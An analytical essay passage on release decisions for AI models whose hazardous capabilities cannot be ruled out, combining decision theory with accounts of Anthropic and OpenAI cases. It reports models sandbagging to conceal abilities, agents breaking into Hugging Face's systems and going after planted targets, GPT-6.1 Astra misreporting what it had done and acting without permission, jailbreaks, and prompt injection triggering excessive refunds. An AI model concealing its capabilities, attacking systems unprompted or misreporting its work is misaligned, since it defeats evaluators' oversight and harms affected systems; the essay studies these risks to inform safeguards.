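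| Range for c | Probability after five clean tests | Worst-case rule | Admissible under Levi's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% to 30% | 0.31% to 7.0% | Restrict | Restrict |
| 1% to 50% | 0.31% to 11.1% | Withhold | Restrict or withhold |
| 0% to 100% | 0.06% to 20% | Withhold | All three |

The worst-case rule always gives an answer, but that answer depends on whichever end of the range is more alarming. With c between 1% and 50%, the developer withholds the model because c could be above about 32%, even if nearly all its evidence points to a lower value. Troffaes (2018), in *Decision Making under Uncertainty using Imprecise Probabilities*, gives a stranger example. A coin has between a 28% and a 70% chance of landing heads, and a person must choose one of six bets. The worst-case rule selects a bet that pays 2.35 either way. Levi's rule would exclude that bet, because at every probability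 in the range some other bet has a higher expected value. The safe bet may still be sensible for someone who badly needs a guaranteed amount.

Peter Gärdenfors and Nils-Eric Sahlin combine the worst-case rule with a judgement about evidence. Their decision maker first discards the probabilities that are too poorly supported to take seriously, then applies the rule to the rest. They call the danger of discarding the correct probability epistemic risk. In the example, a developer that discarded values of c above 30% would restrict the model, and one that kept 50% would withhold it. The decision then depends on the evidence about concealment, as it should, but a company that wants to release its model has a motive to judge the values that weigh against release unreliable. The cut-off is more credible if the developer sets it before calculating which option it leads to.

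Making the range as wide as possible does not help. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* describes a problem called belief inertia. If someone's initial probability for a claim ranges from 0 to 100%, it will still cover that range after any ordinary evidence, because every final probability can be reached from some starting probability. A developer that started with this range for the chance that its model has a capability could never learn from testing it. The last row of the table is less extreme because the prior is still 20%, but Levi's rule cannot exclude any option when every value of c is allowed.

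Ranges also cause trouble when decisions come in a series. In a version of an example by the philosopher Adam Elga, someone who has no idea how a coin is weighted can take two bets. Bet A loses 10 on heads and wins 15 on tails, while bet B wins 15 on heads and loses 10 on tails. Each bet alone has an expected value somewhere between −10 and 15, so she may reasonably refuse it, but if she refuses both, she gives up a certain gain of 5. Elga argued that this counts against using ranges at all. According to the encyclopedia's entry, however, difficulty in choosing does not show that a state of belief is mistaken. The lesson for a developer is to judge linked decisions together. In the release example, releasing the model without safeguards is a bad bet and paying for safeguards on a model that nobody uses is a waste, but doing both amounts to restricted release, which may be worthwhile.

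### The precautionary principle

In the Rio Declaration of 1992, governments agreed that where environmental damage could be serious or irreversible, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures to prevent it. If this mild version of the precautionary principle were applied to AI, a developer could not argue that it needs no safeguards until someone demonstrates the hidden capability. However, the principle does not specify which measures to take.

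Stronger versions of the precautionary principle require whoever creates a possible danger to prove that it is safe. Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, objects that such a rule "leads in no direction at all". Every option carries some risk, including strict regulation and doing nothing, so a rule against unproven risks forbids them all. The strong version also isn't limited to serious or irreversible threats, as he explains in the Cato Institute's *Paralyzing Principle*. Sunstein (2005), in *The Precautionary Principle as a Basis for Decision Making*, proposes balancing costs against benefits instead.

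The objection also applies to AI models. A model that can find weaknesses in networks could help defenders repair them, and withholding it would leave some of those weaknesses open to attackers. Suppose the original payoffs in the illustrative example left out this harm, and that it should count for 0.5. Both kinds of release then gain 0.5 relative to withholding, and the limit for restricted release rises from 7.5% to 12.1%. Even two independent flags would no longer justify withholding the model, so counting only the dangers of release can change the decision even when the test results are the same.

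Sachs (2011), in *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*, defends the principle as a rule about who must produce the evidence. Requiring a firm to show that its product is safe gives it a reason to research the risks, which it would be better off not knowing if it could sell the product until someone proved harm. This is a good reason to make AI developers pay for thorough testing, but it doesn't help them decide what to do when that testing can't establish whether a system is safe.

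In 2006 the philosopher Stephen Gardiner answered the charge that the precautionary principle leads to paralysis by narrowing the principle. He borrowed three conditions from John Rawls for guarding against the worst outcome: the chooser has no reliable probabilities, cares little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees, and could not accept the worst outcome of the alternatives. Gardiner added that the outcomes considered must be realistic. In the example, the choice between full and restricted release comes close to meeting these conditions, because full release offers only 0.2 more and exposes the public to a far larger loss. But restricted release guarantees nothing, and withholding the system would give up a substantial benefit, so the conditions give much weaker support for moving from restricted release to withholding.

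Daniel Steel argued in 2015 that a version of the precautionary principle must specify how strong the evidence of harm has to be, how serious the harm has to be, and which precaution follows. The same version must not also forbid that precaution. If several precautions pass this consistency test, the developer should prefer the one with the smallest downsides. This answers Sunstein's claim that the principle forbids everything, because a small or far-fetched risk from restricting a model will not meet the standard that a credible risk of catastrophe meets. If equally good evidence showed that withholding the model could also lead to catastrophe, Steel's version would rule out withholding too, and the developer would again have to compare probabilities and losses.

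### What another test is worth

More testing costs money and delays whatever good the model would do. The value of a test is the expected value of choosing after seeing the result, minus the expected value of choosing now.

The hypothetical new test described earlier exposes a capable model 80% of the time, even one that conceals its ability from ordinary tests. Of 100,000 hypothetical models with five clean results, about 1,291 have the capability, and the new test would expose 1,033 of them. The developer would withhold those models instead of restricting them, which avoids a loss of 9.9 per exposed model under the illustrative payoffs. Averaged over all 100,000 models, the test is worth 0.10 per model.

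A sixth ordinary test would be worth only 0.004, because it would miss the concealing models again. The developer should therefore be willing to pay about 26 times as much for the new test. If the model's value would accrue evenly over two years, the new test would also justify a delay of about three months, but not six.

If the new test does not detect the capability, the probability that it is present falls to 0.26%. This is just above the limit for full release, so the developer still restricts the model. If a second test, equally good and failing independently of the first, also detects nothing, the probability falls to 0.05% and full release becomes the best choice. Together the two tests are worth 0.27, more than twice as much as one. A developer that valued tests only one at a time could therefore stop testing too early. No amount of testing could be worth more than 0.33, the value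 of learning for certain whether the capability is present.

The mathematician I. J. Good showed in 1967 that, roughly speaking, free information has positive expected value for someone who uses a single probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this result partly fails for someone who uses a range of probabilities, because evidence can widen the range, an effect called dilation. Suppose that the developer in the example can run a free probe but does not know whether its two outputs are labeled correctly. If they are, a flag raises the probability from 1.29% to 3.8% and a clear result lowers it to 0.65%. If the labels are swapped, the effects are reversed. Whichever result appears, the developer goes from a single probability of 1.29% to a range of 0.65% to 3.8%, and the worst-case value of restricted release drops from 0.66 to 0.40. Someone who judged only by worst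 cases might therefore refuse to run the probe, although it would be more sensible to check the labels.

*Deployment-complete benchmarking* (Mansouri and Arai, 2026) gives a procedure for choosing between acting and testing further. It sorts candidates into groups with identical test results. If every candidate in a group calls for the same action, the results are enough to choose that action. If candidates in a group call for different actions, no new statistic computed from the same results can separate them, and the decision maker needs a different measurement. Models that lack the capability and models that conceal it form such a mixed group when both have five clean results, so rescoring those tests cannot tell them apart.

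The procedure was tried on existing scientific data. In Tox21, a collection of toxicity measurements on chemical compounds, the evidence was the results of seven laboratory tests, and the decision depended on an eighth. The procedure decided immediately only if at least 50 known compounds had the same seven results and all of them had the same eighth result. Otherwise it took the eighth measurement. In JARVIS, a collection of materials data, the evidence was a predicted energy, and the decision depended on a different electronic property.

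| | Tox21 | JARVIS |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions when acting on the existing evidence | 1.19% | 20.3% |
| Wrong decisions with the procedure | 0.027% | 0.128% |
| Cases decided without another measurement | 0.66% | 2.46% |
| Highest worthwhile price of a measurement, as a share of the cost of a wrong decision | 1.18% | 20.7% |

The reduction in errors is less impressive than it looks, because the procedure took the decisive measurement in more than 97% of cases, and that measurement gave the right answer. The last row is more useful because it shows how much a measurement was worth. A measurement was worth far more in JARVIS because acting on the existing evidence was so often wrong there.

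In another experiment, Mansouri and Arai let the procedure add one measurement to the JARVIS evidence. The measurement it chose settled 72.0% of cases, with wrong decisions in 0.54% of all cases. Policies that preferred a measurement resembling the existing evidence, or the most uncertain one, settled 15.1% of cases, with wrong decisions in 3.69% of all cases. This supports running a different kind of test instead of repeating the same one. But the experiment covered only 187 materials, and the successful measurement almost duplicated the answer, with a correlation of 0.98. Developers have no comparable measurement for a hidden capability. They can gather more evidence when the existing evidence does not settle the action, but they will sometimes run out of informative tests and have to choose anyway.

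### Steps that nobody can reverse

A company that runs a model on its own computers can tighten the safeguards or switch the model off. It loses that control if it publishes the model's weights, the learned numbers needed to run it, because other people can then copy the weights, remove the model's tendency to refuse harmful requests, and train it further. Further training is a particular worry with hidden capabilities. In the exercise by Taylor and colleagues, training on a single correct demonstration restored the full ability of every sandbagging model.

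Publishing weights calls for a stricter limit even if the harm per month would be no greater than from an ordinary full release. Suppose in the illustrative example that the benefits and losses accrue evenly over two years, and that after one year everyone learns whether the model has the capability. A developer that begins with a restricted release can then move to full release or withdraw the model. Its expected value is

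½[0.8(1 − p) − 9.9p] + ½(1 − p) = 0.9(1 − p) − 4.95p

A company that gives full access on its own computers can also withdraw the model after a year, so it risks only half the loss. Its expected value is (1 − p) − 49.5p, which beats the restricted start if p is below 0.22%, the same limit as before. A company that publishes the weights cannot withdraw them, whatever it later learns, so it risks the whole loss. Its expected value is (1 − p) − 99p, which beats the restricted start only if p is below 0.11%, half the earlier limit.

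The true limit would probably be even lower, because people can use published weights without screening or vetting, and the harm could continue beyond two years. Keeping a choice open until better information arrives has a benefit that economists call quasi-option value. If a year of restricted use would reveal nothing about the capability, waiting would not have this benefit and would only postpone the same risk.

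A developer that withholds a model's weights can usually publish them later, but it cannot take them back after publishing them. Delay can still have irreversible effects, since a researcher who needed the weights to study the model's flaws may have lost the chance by the time the developer publishes them. That loss belongs in the payoffs when the developer compares its options.

*R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026), a proposed method for authorising AI systems, sets stricter rules for irreversible harms, even moderate ones. Srivastava's invented example is a customer-service system that might show one customer's data to another. He rates the harm as moderate, but nobody can make the recipient forget the data, so the stricter rules apply however good the safeguards are. Under these rules, the team that built the system cannot be the only source of evidence, and the person who approves its use cannot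 be the evaluator or the business owner.

### Safety cases that do not depend on inability

The simplest kind of safety case is an argument from inability, that people can use the system safely because it cannot do the harmful thing. That argument is enough for a pocket calculator. It fails for a model that might be hiding an ability, because the inability itself is in doubt. In the illustrative example, the floor for ordinary tests is 1.23%, well above the 0.22% limit for full release.

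The developer then needs an argument that holds even if the capability is present. That argument can rest on safeguards such as vetting users, screening requests, and limiting what the system can reach. The calculation for restricted release already allows for the capability, because it includes the loss that would remain if the model could break into networks. At 1.29%, the safeguards would have to prevent only about 38% of the original loss of 99 for restricted release to beat withholding. At 7.0%, the top of the range for c, they would have to prevent about 89%. The more doubt there is about the capability, the more the case for restricted release depends on the safeguards, and the stronger the evidence for them has to be.

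Safeguards are easier to test than claims of inability, because testers can create the dangerous situation themselves instead of waiting for the model to produce it. In another part of Srivastava's customer-service example, the system can issue refunds, and a separate program checks them against a limit. Hidden instructions in a document led the system to attempt an excessive refund in 3 of 20 trials. Testers then forced 25 excessive refund attempts, and none went through. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate was 13.7%, above the 10% limit the company had set beforehand, so the company could not yet conclude that the safeguard worked. After the company strengthened the check, an independent team forced 60 attempts and none succeeded, lowering the bound to 6.0%. The system could still be tricked into attempting excessive refunds, but the check did not depend on the system refusing. These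 figures are invented, and Srivastava reports no trial of the method on a real system.

He also requires evidence before a safeguard counts. A company may have written the safeguard into its plans, reviewed the design, measured how well it works, or had outsiders confirm the measurement. For serious or irreversible harms, the company must at least have measured how well the safeguard works. Giving a model to only 5% of customers reduces how many people a failure can affect, but does not prevent the failure. In the network example, one malicious user among 50 could be enough to carry out the attack, so a restricted release needs safeguards that block the attack itself.

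How well a safeguard works may depend on what the model can do. A model with a hidden ability to break into networks might be able to break into the system that screens its requests. The limits on a model should therefore operate outside its control, and testers should challenge them with attackers at least as skilled as the model might be. Such a test is hard to arrange if the model might be more skilled than any available attacker.

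Adding safeguards helps less if they tend to fail together. If one safeguard fails 10% of the time and another 20%, both would fail 2% of the time if their failures were independent. Without evidence of independence, according to Srivastava, the rate could be anywhere from 0% to 10%. At 10%, the weaker safeguard adds no protection because it fails whenever the stronger one does.

A long safety case can also give false comfort to the people who rely on it. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, worry that time pressure reduces scrutiny and that AI-written documents can appear coherent even when nobody understands the argument. They propose that the decision maker write a statement showing that she can explain the case, reason from it, predict what would happen in new circumstances, challenge it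 and revise it. She must also list what she does not understand and say whether it matters. They applied the approach to two scenarios and found it workable, but they have not yet tested decision makers this way. Even so, it is reasonable to expect an executive who approves a restricted release to know which finding would make her reverse it.

### Expiry dates and withdrawal triggers

A test result applies to a specific model with specific tools, tested with the best elicitation methods available to the testers at the time. If the developer connects the model to new software, or outsiders find a better way to draw out its abilities, a clean result may no longer support the decision based on it. R-BED therefore gives each piece of evidence a review date, an expiry date where appropriate, and a record of the components it depends on. Permission to operate the system must expire no later than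 the evidence that supports it.

Some test evidence can remain valid after a system changes. Under Srivastava's default rules, a major change to a model invalidates results that depend critically on the model, while a small correction to its instructions may leave them intact. For changes in between, the company either has someone confirm that the evidence still applies or repeats the test by a deadline. For the most dangerous uses, he gives 90 days as an illustrative limit on how long permission should last. A developer whose model changes every month might need a shorter period.

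R-BED allows five decisions: deploy, restrict, escalate to a higher authority, fix and retest, or stop. An unresolved claim never counts as evidence of safety. If the claim concerns a serious or irreversible harm, the company may not deploy the system without restrictions, and may release it with restrictions only if a proven safeguard blocks that harm. This is stricter than the expected-value calculation, which would allow full release despite some doubt if the harm were unlikely enough. The rule could keep a useful system restricted over a remote danger, but a company cannot get around it by choosing a convenient probability.

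The developer should decide before release what would make it withdraw the model. Srivastava suggests stopping a system, pending review, after it causes a serious harm or its only safeguard fails a repeat test, and repairing and retesting it after repeated near misses. Under the illustrative payoffs, weaker evidence should also trigger withdrawal if it raises the probability from 1.29% to above the 7.5% limit, which requires the odds to increase about sixfold. One flag from a probe triples the odds, so ending the restricted release would take two independent flags, which multiply them by nine. Evidence that the model conceals its abilities should also trigger withdrawal if it pushes c above about 32%.

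Writing the trigger down in advance makes it harder for a company to reinterpret an awkward result once customers depend on the model. It works only if someone is looking for the evidence and has the authority to act on it, and it is useless for weights that the company has already published. Srivastava acknowledges that a long series of small changes, each too minor to require a new test, could add up to a substantially different system. He recommends that companies limit how much change can accumulate before they test again, but does not propose a figure.

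## What AI developers have done when they could not rule a capability out

Since early 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI have several times had to decide what to do with a model before they knew whether it had crossed one of their capability thresholds. In February 2025, shortly before Claude 3.7 Sonnet was due to go on sale, members of Anthropic's safety team warned chief executive Dario Amodei that people might be able to use it to make biological weapons. According to Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), which draws on Bloomberg reporting, Amodei delayed the launch even though rivals were hurrying to launch their own models and he was closing an investment round that valued the company at more than $61 billion. After almost a week of tests, the team concluded that the model was less powerful than it had feared, and Anthropic released it with its ordinary safeguards.

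A few days of extra testing settled that case. With the next model, Anthropic had to decide before it had conclusive test results.

### Claude Opus 4

At the time, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which contains its capability thresholds, grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with ASL-3 providing stronger protection than ASL-2. A model needed ASL-3 protection if it could significantly help people with a basic scientific education to obtain, produce or deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

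Anthropic explained that the policy required the higher level of safeguards if a model had reached a threshold, or if the company had not yet determined that it was "sufficiently far below" one. An unfinished evaluation therefore led to the heavier safeguards. If only a positive finding had triggered them, a developer could have released its model with the lighter ones before finishing the evaluation.

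The weak point of the clause is the phrase "sufficiently far", because someone has to measure the distance. An earlier version of the policy mentioned a sixfold safety margin in model scale. In October 2024, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged on its policy page that it had not designed its tests in one area to establish that margin, and that it could not predict such margins with confidence using its techniques. Some of its tests had also lacked basic elicitation, such as letting the model reason in writing or taking the best of several attempts.

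Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with ASL-3 safeguards, although it had not determined whether the model needed them. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (Anthropic, 2025) reports that Opus 4 did clearly better than Claude 3.7 Sonnet on some tasks that stand in for weapons work, including tasks about acquiring viruses, and that some outside testers found it qualitatively different from any model they had tried before. These results did not show that the model could significantly help a novice build a weapon, but they led Anthropic to conclude that it could not rule out the need for ASL-3. Anthropic kept the lighter safeguards for Claude Sonnet 4, a weaker model that had improved less on the same tests.

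Anthropic called this a precaution and said its policy allowed it to use a higher standard than it was sure it needed. On a plain reading, the clause gave it less choice than that suggests. A company that cannot show that a model is far enough below a threshold must either add the safeguards or withhold the model until it can.

The programs that screened conversations initially covered only biological weapons, although the threshold also included chemical, radiological and nuclear ones. They were meant mainly to stop "universal jailbreaks", prompting methods that reliably get round a model's protections, because Anthropic thought an attacker would need help over many conversations. Before the launch, testers, including outside researchers, had found a small number of potentially effective jailbreaks, which Anthropic said it knew how to fix. The company also limited how fast data could leave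 its systems. A model's weights are a very large file, so a thief would need a long time to copy them out and would be easier to catch.

Anthropic planned to keep testing Opus 4 and return it to ASL-2 if it turned out to be below the threshold. Anthropic did rule out the need for ASL-4, the next level up, as its policy required. So a developer that gives a model stronger safeguards because of doubt still has to rule out the capability that would call for even stronger ones.

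### OpenAI's precautionary "High" labels

OpenAI's equivalent policy, described in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), sets out two levels of capability. A model with High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and one with Critical capability could open up new routes. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it releases a model at the High level. At the Critical level, it must also have them during development.

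In July 2025, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, a system that can use a web browser and other software to carry out tasks, as High in biology. The company said this was a precaution, because it had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, its definition of High. Coulton (2025) reported for Bloomberg that in December the company began planning on the assumption that its new models could pose a High risk. OpenAI acted on this assumption without having concluded that it was true. In February 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for programming, became the first that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity, again as a precaution.

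By August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) listed GPT-5.6 Sol among the models OpenAI had assessed at the High level in cybersecurity. This suggests that the High label on GPT-5.3-Codex six months earlier was at most slightly premature, though it doesn't show that the model had reached that level by then. OpenAI could use the releases in between to improve safeguards it would soon need anyway.

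### Claude Opus 4.6 and the threshold for AI research

Automated research was a harder problem for Anthropic in February 2026. A model would cross the AI R&D-4 threshold in the company's policy if it could fully automate the work of a junior AI researcher. Anthropic had to write an "affirmative case" for any model that crossed this threshold, identifying the main dangers from a model with goals of its own and explaining how the company had reduced them.

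Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the threshold. But it added that confidently ruling the threshold out was becoming harder and depended on judgements "more subjective than we would like". When it launched the previous model, Opus 4.5, it had promised a report on the risk of sabotage for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable. It published the report for Opus 4.6 on 10 February.

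Anthropic had handled Opus 4 differently, applying the safeguards without deciding whether the model had crossed the threshold. It found that Opus 4.6 was below the threshold, but still did much of the work required for a model above it. The second approach has an advantage when the doubt is about subjective judgement, because a report on sabotage gives outsiders an argument to examine, unlike a bare statement that the model falls short of a junior researcher. Its drawback is that Anthropic no longer had to meet the standard for models above the threshold. The company had promised a report, which is a weaker commitment than promising to withhold the model if the report was unconvincing.

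### Version 3 of Anthropic's policy

Two weeks later, on 24 February, Anthropic replaced the whole policy. Version 3.0 introduced Frontier Safety Roadmaps, which set out detailed safety goals, and Risk Reports, which estimate the risk from all the models the company has released.

The rewrite also dropped Anthropic's pledge, described in the Opus 4 report, not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm unless it had measures that kept the risk acceptable. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026) that if those measures were not ready, Anthropic would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors.

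In April, version 3.1 of the policy clarified that Anthropic could still pause whenever it thought this appropriate, even if the policy did not require it. This does not restore the old pledge, since a company is always free to pause. The pledge was valuable because it applied even when Anthropic would rather not pause.

Version 3.1 also clarified that the threshold for AI research means AI doubling the overall rate of progress in AI capabilities, compared with 2018 to 2024, not doubling researchers' productivity. This reduces one source of disagreement, but the rate of progress is no easier to measure than productivity. In November, METR researchers who had examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest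 AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press story, adds that they attributed much of the increase to help from AI. The estimate covers one company and one kind of task and uses a different baseline, so it does not show that any model has crossed the threshold, though it makes it harder to defend the claim that none has.

### Astra

OpenAI's handling of its Astra model in August and September 2026 is the fullest public example of a developer acting on doubt and then resolving it. The company was already under pressure over cybersecurity after agents running on other OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July during a test of the agents' hacking skills.

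On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had Critical capability in cybersecurity. It had reached this conclusion the night before, from expert assessments and a few days of internal tests. A model meets the definition if it can do either of two things without a person guiding it:

- find flaws of every level of severity, unknown to the software's makers, in many well-protected critical systems, and write working attacks that exploit them
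- plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target from start to finish, given only a general goal.

The Critical level requires safeguards during development, so OpenAI had to respond before release. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, and monitored every use in which the model could act through software tools. It took these steps without waiting for more tests to confirm the capability.

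Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that, as of an update on 18 August, a significant number of Astra workloads were still waiting for more secure systems. OpenAI had also stopped reinforcement learning, a kind of training, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold. If the new monitoring flagged a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff were expected to pause the activity unless they could establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. The monitoring added about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covered.

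OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026) confirmed that Astra was the first model to meet the Critical threshold. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of writing attacks on known flaws. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen some of those flaws in training, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did far better on this test than GPT-5.6 Sol, and while taking it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In sessions led by experts, it built an attack that took over a computer when a well-protected browser opened a single file, and another that gave an ordinary user full control of a well-protected operating system.

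The published successes involve one browser and one operating system, but the definition refers to "many" critical systems, so OpenAI still had to judge that the ability would carry over to other systems.

Once OpenAI had confirmed the capability, the release depended on its safeguards. Astra refused 91.5% of a set of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden help with hacking, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement, but refusals alone are a poor defence. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, somebody who made ten attempts would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. OpenAI therefore also relied on separate programs that screen requests and on stricter limits for accounts it considered risky.

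The other danger was that Astra might attack something on its own initiative, as the agents had done in July. OpenAI gave it very hard tasks in a simulated version of the same test and planted tempting targets in the surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol went after those targets in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. How much Astra's result shows depends on how many tests OpenAI ran and whether Astra recognised the targets as bait.

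OpenAI began releasing the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. It limited the most advanced cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers and planned to widen access later for people who defend networks. It warned that its safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work. It had restarted its large training run on 28 August.

The doubt lasted less than four weeks, and the warning proved correct, unlike the earlier one about Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Two cases are far too few to estimate how often such warnings are right, but in both, the developer lost several weeks at most by acting before the warning was confirmed.

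### GPT-6.1 Astra was a different kind of case

At the end of September, OpenAI cancelled the release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. Unlike the earlier decision, this one did not concern a capability that OpenAI could not rule out. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, told the *Wall Street Journal* that the model had become worse than its predecessor in two respects (quoted in thezvi, *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*). It was not always honest with users about what it had or had not done, and it went ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when this might be unsafe.

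OpenAI therefore had evidence of bad behaviour, so it did not have to decide what to infer from tests that found no problem. Restricting one function, as it had done with GPT-6 Astra's hacking skills, would not have been enough, because a model that deceives its users may do so in any kind of work. The company planned to train new models from the same base. Four weeks earlier it had called Astra its most aligned model to date, but Astra's good results were a poor guide to how the next model would behave.

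### Safety cases and shared thresholds

On 29 September, OpenAI published guidelines for making reinforcement learning safer. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI treated safety cases as an "aspirational north star" because it did not think it could yet make them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power. One recommendation, which bears directly on clean test results, is that developers track how often a model recognises that it is in a test and set a level at which this blocks further progress. The guidelines covered only training, not internal use or release.

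OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, dated 18 November 2026, went further. The company had introduced safety cases, and a model now had to pass one safety review before moving from research to internal use and another before release. During training, when OpenAI knows least about how a model will behave, it relies mainly on isolation and monitoring, and it thinks frontier models should have no live internet access at that stage. It tests the isolation by having teams of its strongest models try to break out. Using its strongest models makes it less likely that the attackers are weaker than the model being trained, but the test works only if they really try.

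On 30 November, both companies published proposals for rules that would apply to everyone. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* argued for limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, and said these limits could rise as safety techniques improve. It also argued for a series of capability thresholds that a developer could pass only by demonstrating sufficient safeguards. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) set out principles for a law, and Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* describes them in detail.

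| | OpenAI's proposal | Amodei's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the thresholds | Developers, by agreement | A qualified government agency |
| How to measure capability | Perplexity, together with other tests | Left to the agency |
| What a developer must show | Sufficient safeguards, and at the first threshold that people can still monitor the model | Safety and security that have improved to match |
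| Who can stop a model | Not specified | Regulators, at training, internal use or release |

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next word of a text. A developer computes it from the model's predictions, without asking the model to attempt a dangerous task, so it might be harder for a model to fake than a test score. But it is a general measure, and two models with the same perplexity could differ in whether they can break into a network. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that perplexity is also hard to compare between companies and misses improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders cannot check OpenAI's figures, because they come from its own internal code.

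Amodei announced at the same time that Anthropic would delay the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said that no particular incident or concern had prompted the delay, and the model did not yet exist, so Anthropic was not responding to a capability it could not rule out in that model. He also proposed that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to build its successor, except for safety work. That would give evaluators time to find a hidden capability before the model could influence the next one.

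### Companies judge themselves

In every case so far, the company that wanted to release the model also decided whether the evidence was good enough. Under OpenAI's framework, an internal group of leaders recommends safeguards, and management can accept or reject the recommendation, with oversight from a board committee. A decision to pause is no easier for outsiders to check than a decision to release. TechTrenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date for its training run, and that Anthropic alone will decide when its safety work is good enough for the run to begin.

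According to the same post, Anthropic had mentioned a delay of more than a month in the prospectus for its stock market listing, where a false statement could have legal consequences. This is a good reason to believe that Anthropic delayed something, but it does not help in judging whether six weeks was enough.

The companies accept much of the criticism. Amodei wrote that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution. In September, OpenAI called for mandatory national rules based on capability. Since April, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that can appoint some of the company's directors, has been able to request external review of Anthropic's Risk Reports. TheWrap's *Sam Altman Says He Doesn't Know if Anthropic's AI Development Is Safe* reports that OpenAI brought in METR and Apollo Research in November to evaluate its models'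 safety. On the same day, California's attorney general sued OpenAI, alleging that it had failed to contain the systems involved in the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI disputes this.

Outside checks can also be weak. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi supports independent audits but doubts that anyone can write requirements for a risk report that a determined company could not game. He adds that major developers already use outside testers, so a law that only required testing might change little. He also says that the evaluators now working inside the companies lack the full access that employees have. His objections are strongest against rules about paperwork. A regulator that could block a release, as Amodei proposes, could at least act on an unconvincing report.

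### A precautionary label may replace the finding

Precaution can also become a way to avoid finding out whether a model has a capability. Once a developer has applied the stronger safeguards, it has less reason to run the tests that would show whether the model needs them. The public then learns that the company "could not rule out" the capability, which could mean anything from a remote possibility to near certainty. If this happens with one model after another, nobody learns how accurate the tests are, because nobody compares their results with what the models can actually do.

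The best reply is that safeguards are needed sooner than tests can settle the question. Anthropic said that the closer a model comes to a threshold, the longer it takes to determine which side it is on. Waiting for the answer would mean either delaying a useful model or releasing it without protection. A provisional label avoids both, and it need not end the inquiry. In Astra's case, OpenAI kept testing and published a definite answer.

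OpenAI had much to gain from investigating Astra further, because the restrictions at the Critical level affected its own research every day and might have been unnecessary. At a lower level, where the safeguards mostly use computing power and annoy a few legitimate users, the company has less reason to look further. A label such as Critical would be more informative if the developer also published the probability that the model has the capability and a date by which it expected to know more.

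The label also works only if stronger safeguards are ready. Anthropic could apply the ASL-3 safeguards to Opus 4 because it had spent months preparing them. If a developer cannot rule out that a model has reached its highest capability threshold, and it has no adequate safeguards for that threshold, it has to delay the model, withhold it or change the policy.

### Competition and restraint

A developer that holds back a model puts itself at a disadvantage, and its rivals may release a similar model anyway. Since April 2025, OpenAI's framework has allowed OpenAI to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, according to Liberal.gr's *Η OpenAI θα αλλάξει τους μηχανισμούς ασφαλείας* (2025), which follows TechCrunch. OpenAI promised to first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, check that it did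 not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective.

The conditions make the clause more defensible, since a safeguard prevents less harm if attackers can get the same help elsewhere. But OpenAI itself judges whether it has met them. And if several companies adopt such clauses, each can cite another's lapse, so the least careful developer can lower the standard for all. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, criticised another change in the same revision, saying that OpenAI no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models (those given further training) and had left this out of its list of changes. Further training was what recovered the hidden abilities in the exercise by Taylor and colleagues, so this is a bad kind of test to give up.

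It is unclear how much developers lose by holding back. OpenAI said that its pause in September, when it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models, put it at a real competitive disadvantage, and that it had no way of knowing whether other companies applied comparable standards. Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had probably given up much of a lead of several months by holding back its Mythos model from February to June. But WPXI reports that Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher on the day it announced its six-week delay. TechTrenches notes that index funds had to buy the shares that day, so the rise is weak evidence of what investors thought of the delay. The post gives better evidence that the delay did little harm: Anthropic had released two new models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, three weeks before the announcement, so the delay affected a future model and not current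 sales.

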